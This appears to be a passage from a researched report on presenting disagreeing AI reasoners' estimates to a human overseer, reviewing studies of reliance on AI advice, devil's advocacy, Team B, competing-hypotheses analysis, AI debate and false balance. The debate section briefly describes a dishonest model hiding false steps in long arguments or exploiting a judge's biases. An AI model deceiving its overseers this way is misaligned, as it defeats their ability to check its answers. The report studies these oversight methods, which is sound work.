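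Reasons also helped when Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to reconcile forecasts on related questions. The model improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent with the original forecaster's reasoning and by only 2.7 percent without it.

Both systems handled questions about public events, where a news search can often resolve a dispute. A synthesizer can't look up whether the recovery code works, but it could still notice that the estimates differ because only D considered an interrupted save. It could then ask an engineer to test an interrupted save before anyone averages the estimates.

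## How do people decide when their AI advisers disagree?

An overseer may make poor use of a report even if it preserves every estimate and reason. If three reasoners estimate the risk of a serious defect at 10 to 18 percent and a fourth estimates it at 70 percent, she might side with the majority, take the warning seriously, or stop trusting all four. Researchers have started to test how people use conflicting AI advice, and in most of these experiments, people who saw disagreement followed the AI less. Their reliance fell about as much when the AI was right as when it was wrong.

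### Accuracy, reliance and confidence

Studies of AI advice measure several things that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of decisions people get right. Overreliance is how often they follow the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is how often they reject it when it is right. Felt confidence is how sure they say they are, which can change while accuracy stays the same.

Reducing overreliance doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. On yes-or-no questions, if the AI is right with probability a, and O and U are the rates of overreliance and underreliance, then

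accuracy = a × (1 − U) + (1 − a) × (1 − O)

Suppose the AI is right 75 percent of the time, and a warning lowers overreliance by 12 percentage points. The AI gives three right answers for every wrong one, so a 4-point rise in underreliance would cancel the benefit. If the AI were right only half the time, it would take a 12-point rise.

Researchers also mean different things by "appropriate reliance". Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, use it as another name for accuracy. Tsuchiya and Baba ask people for their own answer before showing them any advice. Among the cases where that answer differs from the AI majority's, they record how often people switch when the majority is right and how often people keep their answer when it is wrong. This leaves out people who would have given the AI's answer anyway.

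### Do more advisers help?

Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. People gave a first answer, read the advice and explanations of one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Every adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70 percent.

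The comparison of panel sizes included 260 of these people, about 30 in each group. (The other 88 had three advisers with faces, names and a conversational style, which made no measurable difference to accuracy or reliance.) Three advisers beat one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 percent on the dating task. Predictions of reoffending did not improve significantly. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, though the difference on the dating task was close to significant.

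Tsuchiya and Baba take this to mean that a panel has a best size. But with groups this small, three advisers could have done better than five by chance. The gains were also modest. Someone who ignored the profiles and copied any one adviser would have scored 70 percent on every task, which is more than the typical person with three advisers scored on the dating task.

If advisers of this quality erred independently, the majority view among five would be right 84 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent among three. The advisers here were decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of tests, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. But the trees all learned from the same 500 cases, so they presumably shared many errors, and going from three to five may have given people little extra information.

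### What a single dissenter changes

With three advisers and two possible answers, the panel was either unanimous or split two to one. On the income task, people whose own answer was right kept it only 21 percent of the time when all three advisers disagreed with them, but 60 percent of the time when one adviser agreed.

That looks like protection against bad advice, but the dissenter made people resist good advice too. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer:

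| Task | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split, majority right | Split, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People switched to the majority's answer at similar rates whether it was right or wrong, which suggests they had trouble telling good advice from bad. On two tasks, they switched slightly more often to a unanimous panel that was wrong, though many people probably saw only a few such panels, so gaps of a few points mean little. On the income task, people who started out disagreeing with the majority ended up right 57 percent of the time when the panel was unanimous and 51 percent when it was split. The dissenter helped some people keep a correct answer but kept at least as many from switching to one.

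On all three tasks, people were less confident after their advisers split two to one than they had been before seeing any advice. But they were also more accurate. An overseer who feels less sure after reading a divided report may still have learned something from it.

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, found a similar pattern when one AI contradicted itself. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three passages that an AI had supposedly written in reply. Each passage gave either the right answer, the United Kingdom, or a wrong one, Germany. When all the passages agreed, 95 percent of the people who had guessed differently adopted the AI's answer, and the figure was the same for right and wrong answers. When three passages split two to one, 71 percent of the people who had started out wrong switched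 to the majority answer when it was right, and 69 percent of those who had started out right switched to it when it was wrong.

Contradictions also lowered people's opinion of the AI. Lee and colleagues report that contradictions improved comprehension too, but only for people who read two passages rather than three. This benefit appeared only after a statistical adjustment for factors such as how many of the passages were right, and average comprehension scores were about the same with and without contradictions. The scoring also rewarded true answers, so someone who fully understood a false passage about Germany would lose marks for repeating it. The study asked only one question about one fact, so it is hard to know how far any of this generalises.

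### Were the split cases simply harder?

Tsuchiya and Baba's panels split when their decision trees happened to disagree, so the splits were not randomly assigned and were more likely on hard cases. Consistent with this, before people saw any advice, they were less confident on the income cases that would split three advisers (3.47 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 3.90 for the rest). The same was true of dating cases, but not of reoffending cases. On the unanimous income cases, people's first answers were already so good that the advice did not improve them.

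This matters most for the panels of five. People became more accurate after a 4 to 1 split, but not significantly after 3 to 2, and Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a nearly even split confuses people. A simpler explanation is that the advice was weak. A 3 to 2 vote suggests that the whole pool of trees was close to evenly divided, and a majority drawn from an evenly divided pool is right about half the time, so people can't gain much from it even if they aren't confused. Their confidence fell sharply after 3 to 2 splits on two of the tasks, which is consistent with confusion, but it should also fall if they correctly saw that the majority was weak.

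Harder cases are a less convincing explanation for why people switched to a split panel's answer only about half as often as to a unanimous one's. People should be less sure of their own answers on harder cases, and so more willing to switch. The dissenter therefore probably had some effect.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by controlling how hard the cases were for the AI. In the experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the overall verdict, and half also saw the two partial ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the partial verdicts agreed.

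| | Followed a right verdict | Followed a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Partial verdicts agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Partial verdicts agreed, shown | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Partial verdicts disagreed, hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Partial verdicts disagreed, shown | 69.4% | 53.3% |

Visible agreement made people follow the AI more, even when the AI was wrong, but visible disagreement had almost no effect. One possible reason is that the overall verdict stayed on the screen, so people may have assumed that the AI had already settled the conflict. If so, a merged answer at the top of a panel's report could make readers ignore the disagreement shown just below it.

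Participants had some reason to treat agreement as a good sign, since nobody told them that the researchers had made it uninformative. But both partial verdicts came from the same model, and people seem to have treated them as two sources, much as the overseer might count A, B and C as three sources.

Showing agreement did raise accuracy on those cars by almost 4 points, but only because the AI was better at the task than the people were. The four groups were right 62 to 67 percent of the time and would have scored 75 percent by copying the AI. When they overrode it, they introduced about twice as many errors as they corrected. If they had been better than the AI at judging cars, the same display would have made them less accurate. The effect on wrong verdicts also rests on only eight cars for which the AI's partial verdicts agreed but its overall verdict was wrong.

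Half of the participants also got written explanations. They followed right verdicts more often (74.6 percent of the time, against 69.9) and overrode wrong ones about as often as people without explanations. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that the explanations helped people spot errors, because the difference between the effects on right and wrong verdicts could easily be due to chance.

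### The price of a second opinion

In three experiments by Lu and colleagues, people decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI advised them on all 20 reviews and was right on about 15. In the first experiment, with 428 people, most also saw another worker's judgment of each review. When that worker came from a group that usually agreed with the AI, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6. By the formula above, those changes would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points, and the researchers found no significant change in accuracy. The same second opinions would have raised accuracy if the AI had been right less than about two thirds of the time.

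A contrary opinion made people follow the AI less whether or not the AI was right. That may be partly because many of the opinions were wrong. The researchers took them from three groups of workers, who agreed with the AI often, about half the time, or seldom. The reported agreement rates imply that these groups were right on about 72, 52 and 42 percent of the reviews, respectively, so the group that agreed least was less accurate than a coin toss. Yet people who saw that group's opinions were more confident in their correct decisions than people who saw no second opinion.

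There is also reason to doubt that the participants read the reviews. Each review was 280 to 300 words long, and the typical participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review. People who barely look at the reviews can base their decisions on little except whether the advisers agree.

In their second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues reused the crowd workers' judgments but told some participants that the judgments came from another AI. The label made no significant difference to how people treated the opinions. Second opinions again lowered overreliance in most groups and raised underreliance in all four, and people in two groups became significantly less accurate. The experiment doesn't show how people would treat a real second model, which might misjudge different reviews than crowd workers do.

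The third experiment, with 336 people, let some of them decide when to ask for a second opinion. About a third of those with this option used it. Among the 31 who asked workers who usually agreed with the AI, overreliance was 47 percent, compared with 61 percent in a matched group without the option. Underreliance did not rise significantly. Accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent in the matched group, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the paper's most encouraging result but also its least secure, because the people who asked chose to, and they may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed.

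An adviser can also give reasons for its opposition. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024) asked 178 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Some saw only the AI's verdict, with the supporting words highlighted. Others also saw a second model's opposite verdict and the words that supported it. The second group followed the AI's mistakes significantly less often, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the first group's. People followed the AI's mistakes more often when a single model highlighted evidence on both sides than when a second model made the opposing case.

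The researchers used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, and the main AI was right on 12 of the 20 (60 percent), compared with 87 percent of reviews in general. When an AI is right 60 percent of the time, a 3-point fall in overreliance offsets a 2-point rise in underreliance. Offsetting the same rise would take a fall of more than 13 points if the AI were right 87 percent of the time. Routinely showing people an opposing explanation could therefore do more harm than good when their AI adviser is usually right.

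### Do people feel pressure from a group of AIs?

People may follow a majority because they think it is probably right (informational conformity) or because they dislike being the odd one out (normative conformity). In Solomon Asch's experiments on comparing the lengths of lines, people went along with a group's unanimous but obviously wrong answer about a third of the time. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two attempts to reproduce the effect with groups of robots, only one of which found significant conformity.

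Tsuchiya and Baba think that their participants both counted votes and felt some social influence. The evidence that they felt pressure is weak. People with three or five advisers gave average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6, on a scale from 0 to 6, when asked whether the AIs seemed pushy. Tsuchiya and Baba also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or thought the AI more intelligent, switched more often. Three of the 18 correlations were statistically significant, when about one would be expected by chance.

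People may feel more pressure to conform when they talk with AI advisers than when they read a list of predictions. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) reports that people who discussed a topic with several AI agents moved further towards the agents' opinion than people who talked to fewer. They also felt more pressure to conform, especially when the agents disagreed with them.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in scripted group chats with three agents built on GPT-4o and asked for each person's opinion and confidence over four rounds. In one version, all three agents argued against the person throughout. In another, one agent opposed the person and two agreed. A third version began with the same split, but the two supporters switched to the opposing side one after the other.

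On factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when only one did. Lee and Lee suggest that a single dissenter slows people down and makes them think. But people who faced one opponent also had two agents arguing for their original opinion, which is enough reason to keep it.

People who watched agents change sides ended up more confident than people who faced a lone opponent to the end. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody has added any. Some participants instead became suspicious of agents that switched without explaining why. If the overseer watched D's estimate move down towards the others' during a discussion, she might become more confident than D's reasons for moving would justify. The workshop paper reports opinions and confidence but not accuracy, so it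 does not show whether anybody decided worse.

### Why a vague range can be more comfortable

The overseer may already have her own view when she reads the panel's estimates. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) found that people who revise an estimate after reading several other opinions give little weight to those far from their own, which Lu and colleagues describe as an egocentric bias. If the overseer had guessed 12 percent, she would find A, B and C easy to believe and might dismiss D as an outlier without weighing the evidence behind it. If she had guessed 60 percent, she might dismiss A, B and C in the same way.

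People also dislike conflict between experts in itself. In Smithson's experiments (1999), people generally preferred two sources that agreed on something vague to two equally believable sources that contradicted each other, even when the information was equivalent. They also found the conflicting sources less credible. Professionals show this aversion too. Cabantous (2007) asked 78 French actuaries to price insurance against risks whose probability was uncertain, and they charged more when the experts' estimates conflicted than when the experts gave an imprecise estimate.

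The preference can be sensible. Conflicting precise figures may reveal that somebody is overconfident or has missed something, whereas a shared range makes clear that the risk is hard to estimate. The preference also tempts whoever writes the report to combine separate estimates into one range. Readers would probably be more comfortable with "The panel puts the risk at 10 to 70 percent" than with the four separate estimates. But that range would suggest that all four reasoners were equally unsure, when three of them are close together and the fourth disagrees for a specific reason.

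### Would professionals do better?

Most of the people in the AI experiments were members of the public recruited online, with no special training in the task and little to lose from a wrong answer. Specialists have more knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast-imaging cases, with an AI risk estimate that either fit the case or conflicted with it. The residents recommended the right next step 84.0 percent of the time when the estimate fit the case and 67.3 percent of the time when it conflicted.

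Nearly all of that drop came from the less experienced residents. The advanced residents went from 90.7 to 89.3 percent, while the others, judging by the overall figures, fell from about 77 to 45 percent. The residents did notice something was wrong, since their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 when it fitted the case and 2 when it didn't. As in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, doubting the AI was not enough to give people a better answer.

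*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* surveyed 61 senior British cardiologists about how they respond when an AI contradicts their diagnosis. In both studies, a doctor had one AI to agree or disagree with. A specialist whose AI advisers disagree with each other has a different problem, because rejecting one adviser's answer can mean accepting another's.

The people in these experiments also had no way to test an answer, whereas the overseer can test one with an engineer's help. If they doubted the AI, they could only rely on their own judgment or, at most, ask for another opinion.

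## Does it help to make AI reasoners argue opposite sides?

If all four reasoners had put the chance of a serious defect at about 15 percent, the company could still give the overseer an opposing view by telling one of them to argue that the release is unsafe. The report might then look much like the one with D's objection. But D reached its conclusion by reading the recovery code, while an appointed critic would argue for a defect whatever the code contained.

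A decision maker can learn more from the fact that a reasoner objects if it wasn't assigned to object. Suppose that a release has a 15 percent chance of being defective, and that a reasoner with no assigned side objects to 60 percent of defective releases and 10 percent of sound ones. Its objection raises the chance of a defect to about 51 percent. An appointed critic objects to every release, so its objection leaves the chance at 15 percent. Only the content of the critic's argument can justify changing that estimate, for example if it points to a line of code that an engineer can check.

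### Team B

Organisations assigned people to disagree long before they had AI. A devil's advocate is a group member who argues against the view the group favours. A red team is a separate group that attacks a plan or conclusion. One red team gave Obama his lowest estimate of the chance that bin Laden was in Abbottabad. In competitive analysis, a second team studies the same evidence as the first and writes its own report.

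The best-known competitive analysis took place in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed with some reason that the national estimates understated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. According to the CIA's retrospective *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the agencies predicted in 1964 that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Even the Air Force, which dissented, predicted no more than 900. CIA director William Colby resisted the board's proposal for a rival analysis, but his successor, George Bush, let three outside teams, together known as Team B, examine the agencies' data.

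Two of the teams studied technical questions about missile accuracy and air defences. The third, under Richard Pipes of Harvard, studied Soviet objectives. It concluded that within ten years the Soviet leaders might well expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly.

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed how the teams had worked but declined to judge who was right. It praised the technical teams, which had exchanged arguments with the agencies and contributed constructively. It found that the choice of members for the objectives team had "predetermined" the outcome. The agencies had also sent fairly junior specialists to argue against famous outsiders, so the debate was a poor test of whose analysis was better.

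Three senators on the committee added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker, and pointed out that agencies could already dissent. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that an inquiry into why past estimates had misled should naturally use people who disagreed with them. Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of two opposing arguments without asking which one is correct.

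Later evidence went against Team B. The CIA retrospective concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also described a relentless military build-up just as Soviet leaders were slowing the growth of their spending. When Team B found no intelligence about a new Soviet method of detecting submarines, it treated the lack of evidence as ominous, much as analysts later did with Iraq.

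Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of Team B's report and argues that some of the analytical habits Team B criticised persist. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a commentary held by the CIA, calls the charge that the agencies consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic", but accepts the complaint that they put too little effort into understanding Soviet thinking. A critic can evidently identify a real weakness in the method even when its own answer is wrong.

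Pipes and his colleagues believed what they argued. But the organisers had picked people known for their sombre views, so the president learned little from their sombre report that he could not have predicted from the list of members. A company would repeat this mistake if it ran ten models, picked the one with the highest estimate and presented that estimate as an independent check.

### Real dissenters and appointed ones

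Psychologists have compared sincere dissenters with people assigned to disagree. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested three kinds of devil's advocate, whose real opinions matched the assigned position, contradicted it, or were unknown. A sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth says in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't really argue with somebody who is pretending.

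Real disagreement also affects which information a group looks for. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the outset, and some had a devil's advocate. Groups tended to seek information that supported the option they favoured, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) also report that an appointed dissenter reduces the bias, but by less than a real one.

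Real disagreement can lead to better decisions too. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. As in the hiring task for AI agents, the members had to combine what they knew to identify the best candidate. Groups that disagreed at the start found the best candidate more often than groups whose members all began with the same wrong choice. This was true even when every member of a divided group started with a wrong choice, because divided groups discussed the case more intensively. D's objection could therefore be useful even if the recovery code is fine, because it might lead somebody to find a different fault.

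In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which somebody builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. In their 25 groups, devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. So a critic that only attacks A's reasoning may be more useful than one that must also make the case for a defect.

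The results may not carry over to AI reasoners. A sincere dissenter's advantage probably comes partly from how listeners treat someone who means it, and an overseer may not think of any model as sincere. But when a reasoner objects without being told to, the fact that it objected still gives her information that an appointed critic's objection doesn't.

### Techniques that assign nobody a side

Intelligence agencies also teach structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to counter bias. In one of the most popular, the analysis of competing hypotheses, each analyst considers several answers without having to argue for any of them. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks which evidence is inconsistent with which hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between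 them, so it is set aside. The analyst then chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day's training in it. The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence such as the language he spoke. They knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe and each tribe's share of the population, so there was a correct answer.

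| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how informative each piece was | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |

The trained analysts were more thorough but not detectably more accurate, and both groups did little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. (The untrained figure for matching conclusions covers only the 16 analysts whose working Dhami and colleagues could assess.)

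One reason is that the technique leaves out starting odds. The Conda made up 30 percent of the population, and the evidence raised the chance that the man was Conda to 46 percent. The Acanda made up 5 percent, and the evidence raised the chance that he was Acanda to 8 percent. Both chances rose by a little over half, so the evidence alone favours the two tribes about equally. The man was still almost six times as likely to be Conda, because there were six times as many Conda in the population. A software reviewer using the technique could similarly forget how rarely releases have serious defects.

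Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment tested the technique more as people use it than as its inventor designed it. The experiment also supplied all four hypotheses, so it couldn't show whether a table of hypotheses would help someone think of a new one. In the running case, D's main contribution was thinking of an interrupted save.

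Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities these analysts gave and found that the trained group's were less coherent and marginally less accurate. Correcting the probabilities mathematically so that they added up, and averaging them across analysts, improved accuracy much more than the training did.

### How debate is supposed to favour the truth

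In AI debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to train systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. Developers would reward whichever model won, so if honest arguments usually win, the models should learn to be honest.

Honest arguments might have an advantage because it may be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Suppose one model claims that the recovery code never loses a record. The judge can't read thousands of lines, but the opponent can, and it needs to find only one case where the claim fails. The judge may then be able to check just that case. A model that invents a fault can also be refuted, because its opponent can quote the code that handles the supposed fault.

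Making AI reasoners argue opposite sides helps only if the opponent can find the flaw in an argument and the judge can recognise it. A dishonest model might hide a false step in an argument so long that nobody can find it, or exploit the judge's biases, which researchers call judge hacking.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of early experiments as mixed. In 2022, short debates about a text didn't help judges who couldn't read all of it. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, since the judge could learn from what they quoted. But another team found in 2024 that, without such hidden information, judges didn't consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

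### What happens when people judge the debates

Most studies compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer the experimenters assign it, right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate beat consultancy for every type of judge. After a debate, people judged the factual claims correctly 70.1 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 69.8 percent of the time. Models told to play particular people were correct up to 78.5 percent of the time.

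Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in all. They used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft, and recruited participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

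Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, a statistically significant gain. With a single consultant, it went from 51.25 to 48.75 percent. But the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, chance could easily produce the 9-point gap between their final scores.

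A consultant that argues for the false answer half the time is also a poor stand-in for an ordinary AI adviser. Five commercial models answered the same questions before reading any debate, and they were right 85 to 93 percent of the time. A person who copied one of them would have done far better than the people who read the debates. Supporters of debate can reply that they designed it for cases where nobody can trust the adviser, perhaps because it is deceptive or because nobody can check the answer. That is a fair defence of debate as a method for training advanced systems, but a weaker reason for the overseer to replace her reasoners' honest estimates with arguments for opposite sides.

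Some results are more encouraging. Of the people who judged a debate on the question they were later asked about, 61.3 percent were right, but of the judgments made with at least 75 percent confidence, 74 percent were right. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

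Model judges are a less reliable substitute for human judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0, though that drop could be due to chance. Truth may not have a natural advantage. The researchers told some model judges to start from true beliefs and others from false ones, then had them discuss the debate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent.

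The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with having the two advisers work through their disagreement together. The weakest model judge did 6.3 percentage points better with cooperation than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. The researchers suggest that strong judges can learn from the conflict, whereas weak ones find it easier to check an agreed answer. But cooperation can also lead the advisers to drop a correct objection, and a weak judge is less likely to notice.

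Even a good debate doesn't give the overseer a probability of a defect to compare with her threshold for holding the release. If "safe" wins the debate, the chance of a defect could still be 5 percent or 45 percent, so she may need to hold the release even when the case for safety is stronger.

### False balance

Making reasoners argue opposite sides can also make a lopsided question look even. Suppose 95 of 100 reasoners consider a release safe and five don't. If the report gives one argument for each side, a reader may think the reasoners are evenly split. This error is called false balance, and it is the opposite of false consensus. Critics have accused journalists of it for decades, particularly over climate change, and Northwestern University (2022) reports research which found that it can lead audiences to doubt a scientific consensus.

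*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether printing the true count beside opposing arguments prevents them from distorting people's perception of expert consensus. In one experiment, 393 people saw how a panel of leading economists had responded to a statement. For example, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, 5 percent were uncertain and 2 percent disagreed. Some participants saw only these percentages. Others also read a comment from one economist on each side, and knew that the comments had been chosen this way.

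The pair of comments made people think the economists agreed less on the two questions with a strong consensus, but made little difference on the two questions that divided the panel. People who read the comments were also less likely to think the near-unanimous economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

Koehler found a similar pattern with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked each film, and some also read extracts from its most positive and most negative reviews. In the third experiment, the extracts lowered people's estimates of acclaimed films' scores only from about 89 to 84 out of 100, but lowered their ratings of how much the critics agreed much further, from 3.6 to 2.5. The extracts also affected people's ability to tell acclaimed films from mediocre ones more in this experiment, where they had to rate each extract, than in the other two, where they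 could skim. An overseer who reads both sides carefully may therefore be more susceptible to this effect than one who skims them.

The dissenters in these experiments were real economists and critics, and Koehler measured perceptions rather than decisions. But the same distortion could lead to a wrong decision in the running case. If all four reasoners put the risk at 15 percent, releasing has an expected cost of $60,000 and holding costs $100,000. An appointed critic's eloquent page might make the choice look evenly balanced, and the decision maker would then hold a release that she should approve.

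### Would a label be enough?

Supporters of appointed critics can accept all this and still argue that a critic may expose a weak step in the majority's reasoning. They would add that the critic can't distort the count if the report labels its role and leaves it out of the vote.

The second half of that argument is too optimistic. Koehler's participants had an exact count and knew how the comments had been selected, but the comments still influenced them. A label can also fail in the opposite direction. Nemeth's work suggests people take an argument less seriously when they know its author is playing a role. An overseer might therefore feel less certain about a sound release and still ignore the critique's one good point.

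The first half is stronger when somebody can check what the critic found. If the critic writes, "Nobody has interrupted a save," an engineer can run that test, and the result is just as informative if the critic didn't believe the objection. If the critic writes only that complex systems often fail in unexpected ways, which could be said of any release, the engineer has nothing to test. The company could require an appointed critic to name one specific fault and one test that would reveal it, and send both to the engineer before anyone writes them up as an opposing view.

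The company could also show the critique to the original reasoners and ask for new estimates. If A then moved from 10 to 40 percent, its new estimate would count, since nobody had told A which side to take. But the company would still need to check the change, because plausible but false explanations often persuade models.

None of these experiments tested a labelled critic on a panel of AI reasoners, but a company can test one on its own past releases. It can have the critic argue against twenty releases that turned out to be sound and twenty that turned out to be defective, then ask engineers who don't know which is which to rate how persuasive each argument is. If the engineers find the critic just as persuasive about the sound releases, the company should ignore how persuasive it is about the next one.

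## What should the overseer be shown?

The overseer has four analyses of one release and perhaps five minutes for all of them. The company could put any of six things in front of her:

| Format | What it preserves | What it hides | Reading time | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled number alone | An estimate to compare with her threshold | The spread, the reasons and the averaging rule | Seconds | Tested for accuracy, not as a display |
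| Vote count | The fact that somebody disagrees | How far apart the estimates are, and why | Seconds | Tested on people, who followed split panels less whether they were right or wrong |
| Full reports side by side | Everything the reasoners wrote | Nothing, but she has to find the differences herself | Half an hour or more | Tested only with short texts |
| Majority report with an attributed dissent | The dissenter's conclusion, and its reasons if it gives them | Differences within the majority | A few minutes | Borrowed from intelligence agencies |
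| Table of agreements and differences | Which points the reasoners share and which they dispute | Which difference matters to the decision | A few minutes | One small test of comprehension |
| Statement of the deciding point | What the disagreement turns on and what would settle it | Other differences, and how many reasoners take each side | Under a minute | Mostly proposed |

The pooled number and the vote count give her nothing to check. Full reports contain D's reason, but it may be on the fifth page of the fourth report, and four reports of 2,000 words each take more than half an hour to read at an ordinary speed. A majority report with D's dissent attached would make the reason easier to find. But if A, B and C reached their low estimates for incompatible reasons, it would also make them look more united than they are. A table would show those differences, but it might give a disagreement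 about code comments as much space as one about lost records.

The last format could be two sentences long: "Only D read the recovery code. Interrupting a save would show whether D is right." This tells her a lot in few words, if the writer has picked the right difference. But if all four reasoners had relied on the same tests and agreed, there would be no disagreement to describe, and she would still need to know about the tests.

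NASA asks its engineers for roughly a combination of the last three. According to its *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a memo on a dispute defines the issue, lists the facts that both sides accept, and gives each side's position with its rationale, consequences and recommendation. A representative of each view approves the text, so the majority can't reword the objection without the dissenters' agreement. Starting with the agreed facts also narrows the dispute. All four reasoners would accept that the new version passed its tests and that the tests never interrupt a save, so they would only need to argue about the recovery code.

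### Can readers find the deciding point?

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that shows where lines of reasoning diverge. Four open models each answer a question three times. Another model breaks the 12 attempts into steps, merges steps that make the same claim, and counts how many attempts include each claim. The reader sees a small graph with the best-supported path to the majority answer and the best-supported path to the minority answer.

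Eighteen graduate students each examined six questions about tax law, medicine or short stories. They saw two questions as graphs, two as transcripts of a debate between models, and two as the full 12 attempts with a vote count. They had to identify the main point behind the majority's answer and the step at which the answers diverged. They were right 82 percent of the time with the graphs, 82 percent with the attempts and 79 percent with the transcripts. The median times were 3.4, 5.1 and 4.4 minutes, and 14 of the 18 preferred the graphs. (An appendix gives 2.9 minutes for the graphs and a p-value of 0.06 for their speed advantage over the attempts, so chance could explain it.)

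The majority was wrong on half of the questions, but the researchers didn't ask the students which answer they would now accept. The study suggests that people can understand a disagreement with less effort, but it doesn't show whether they make better decisions.

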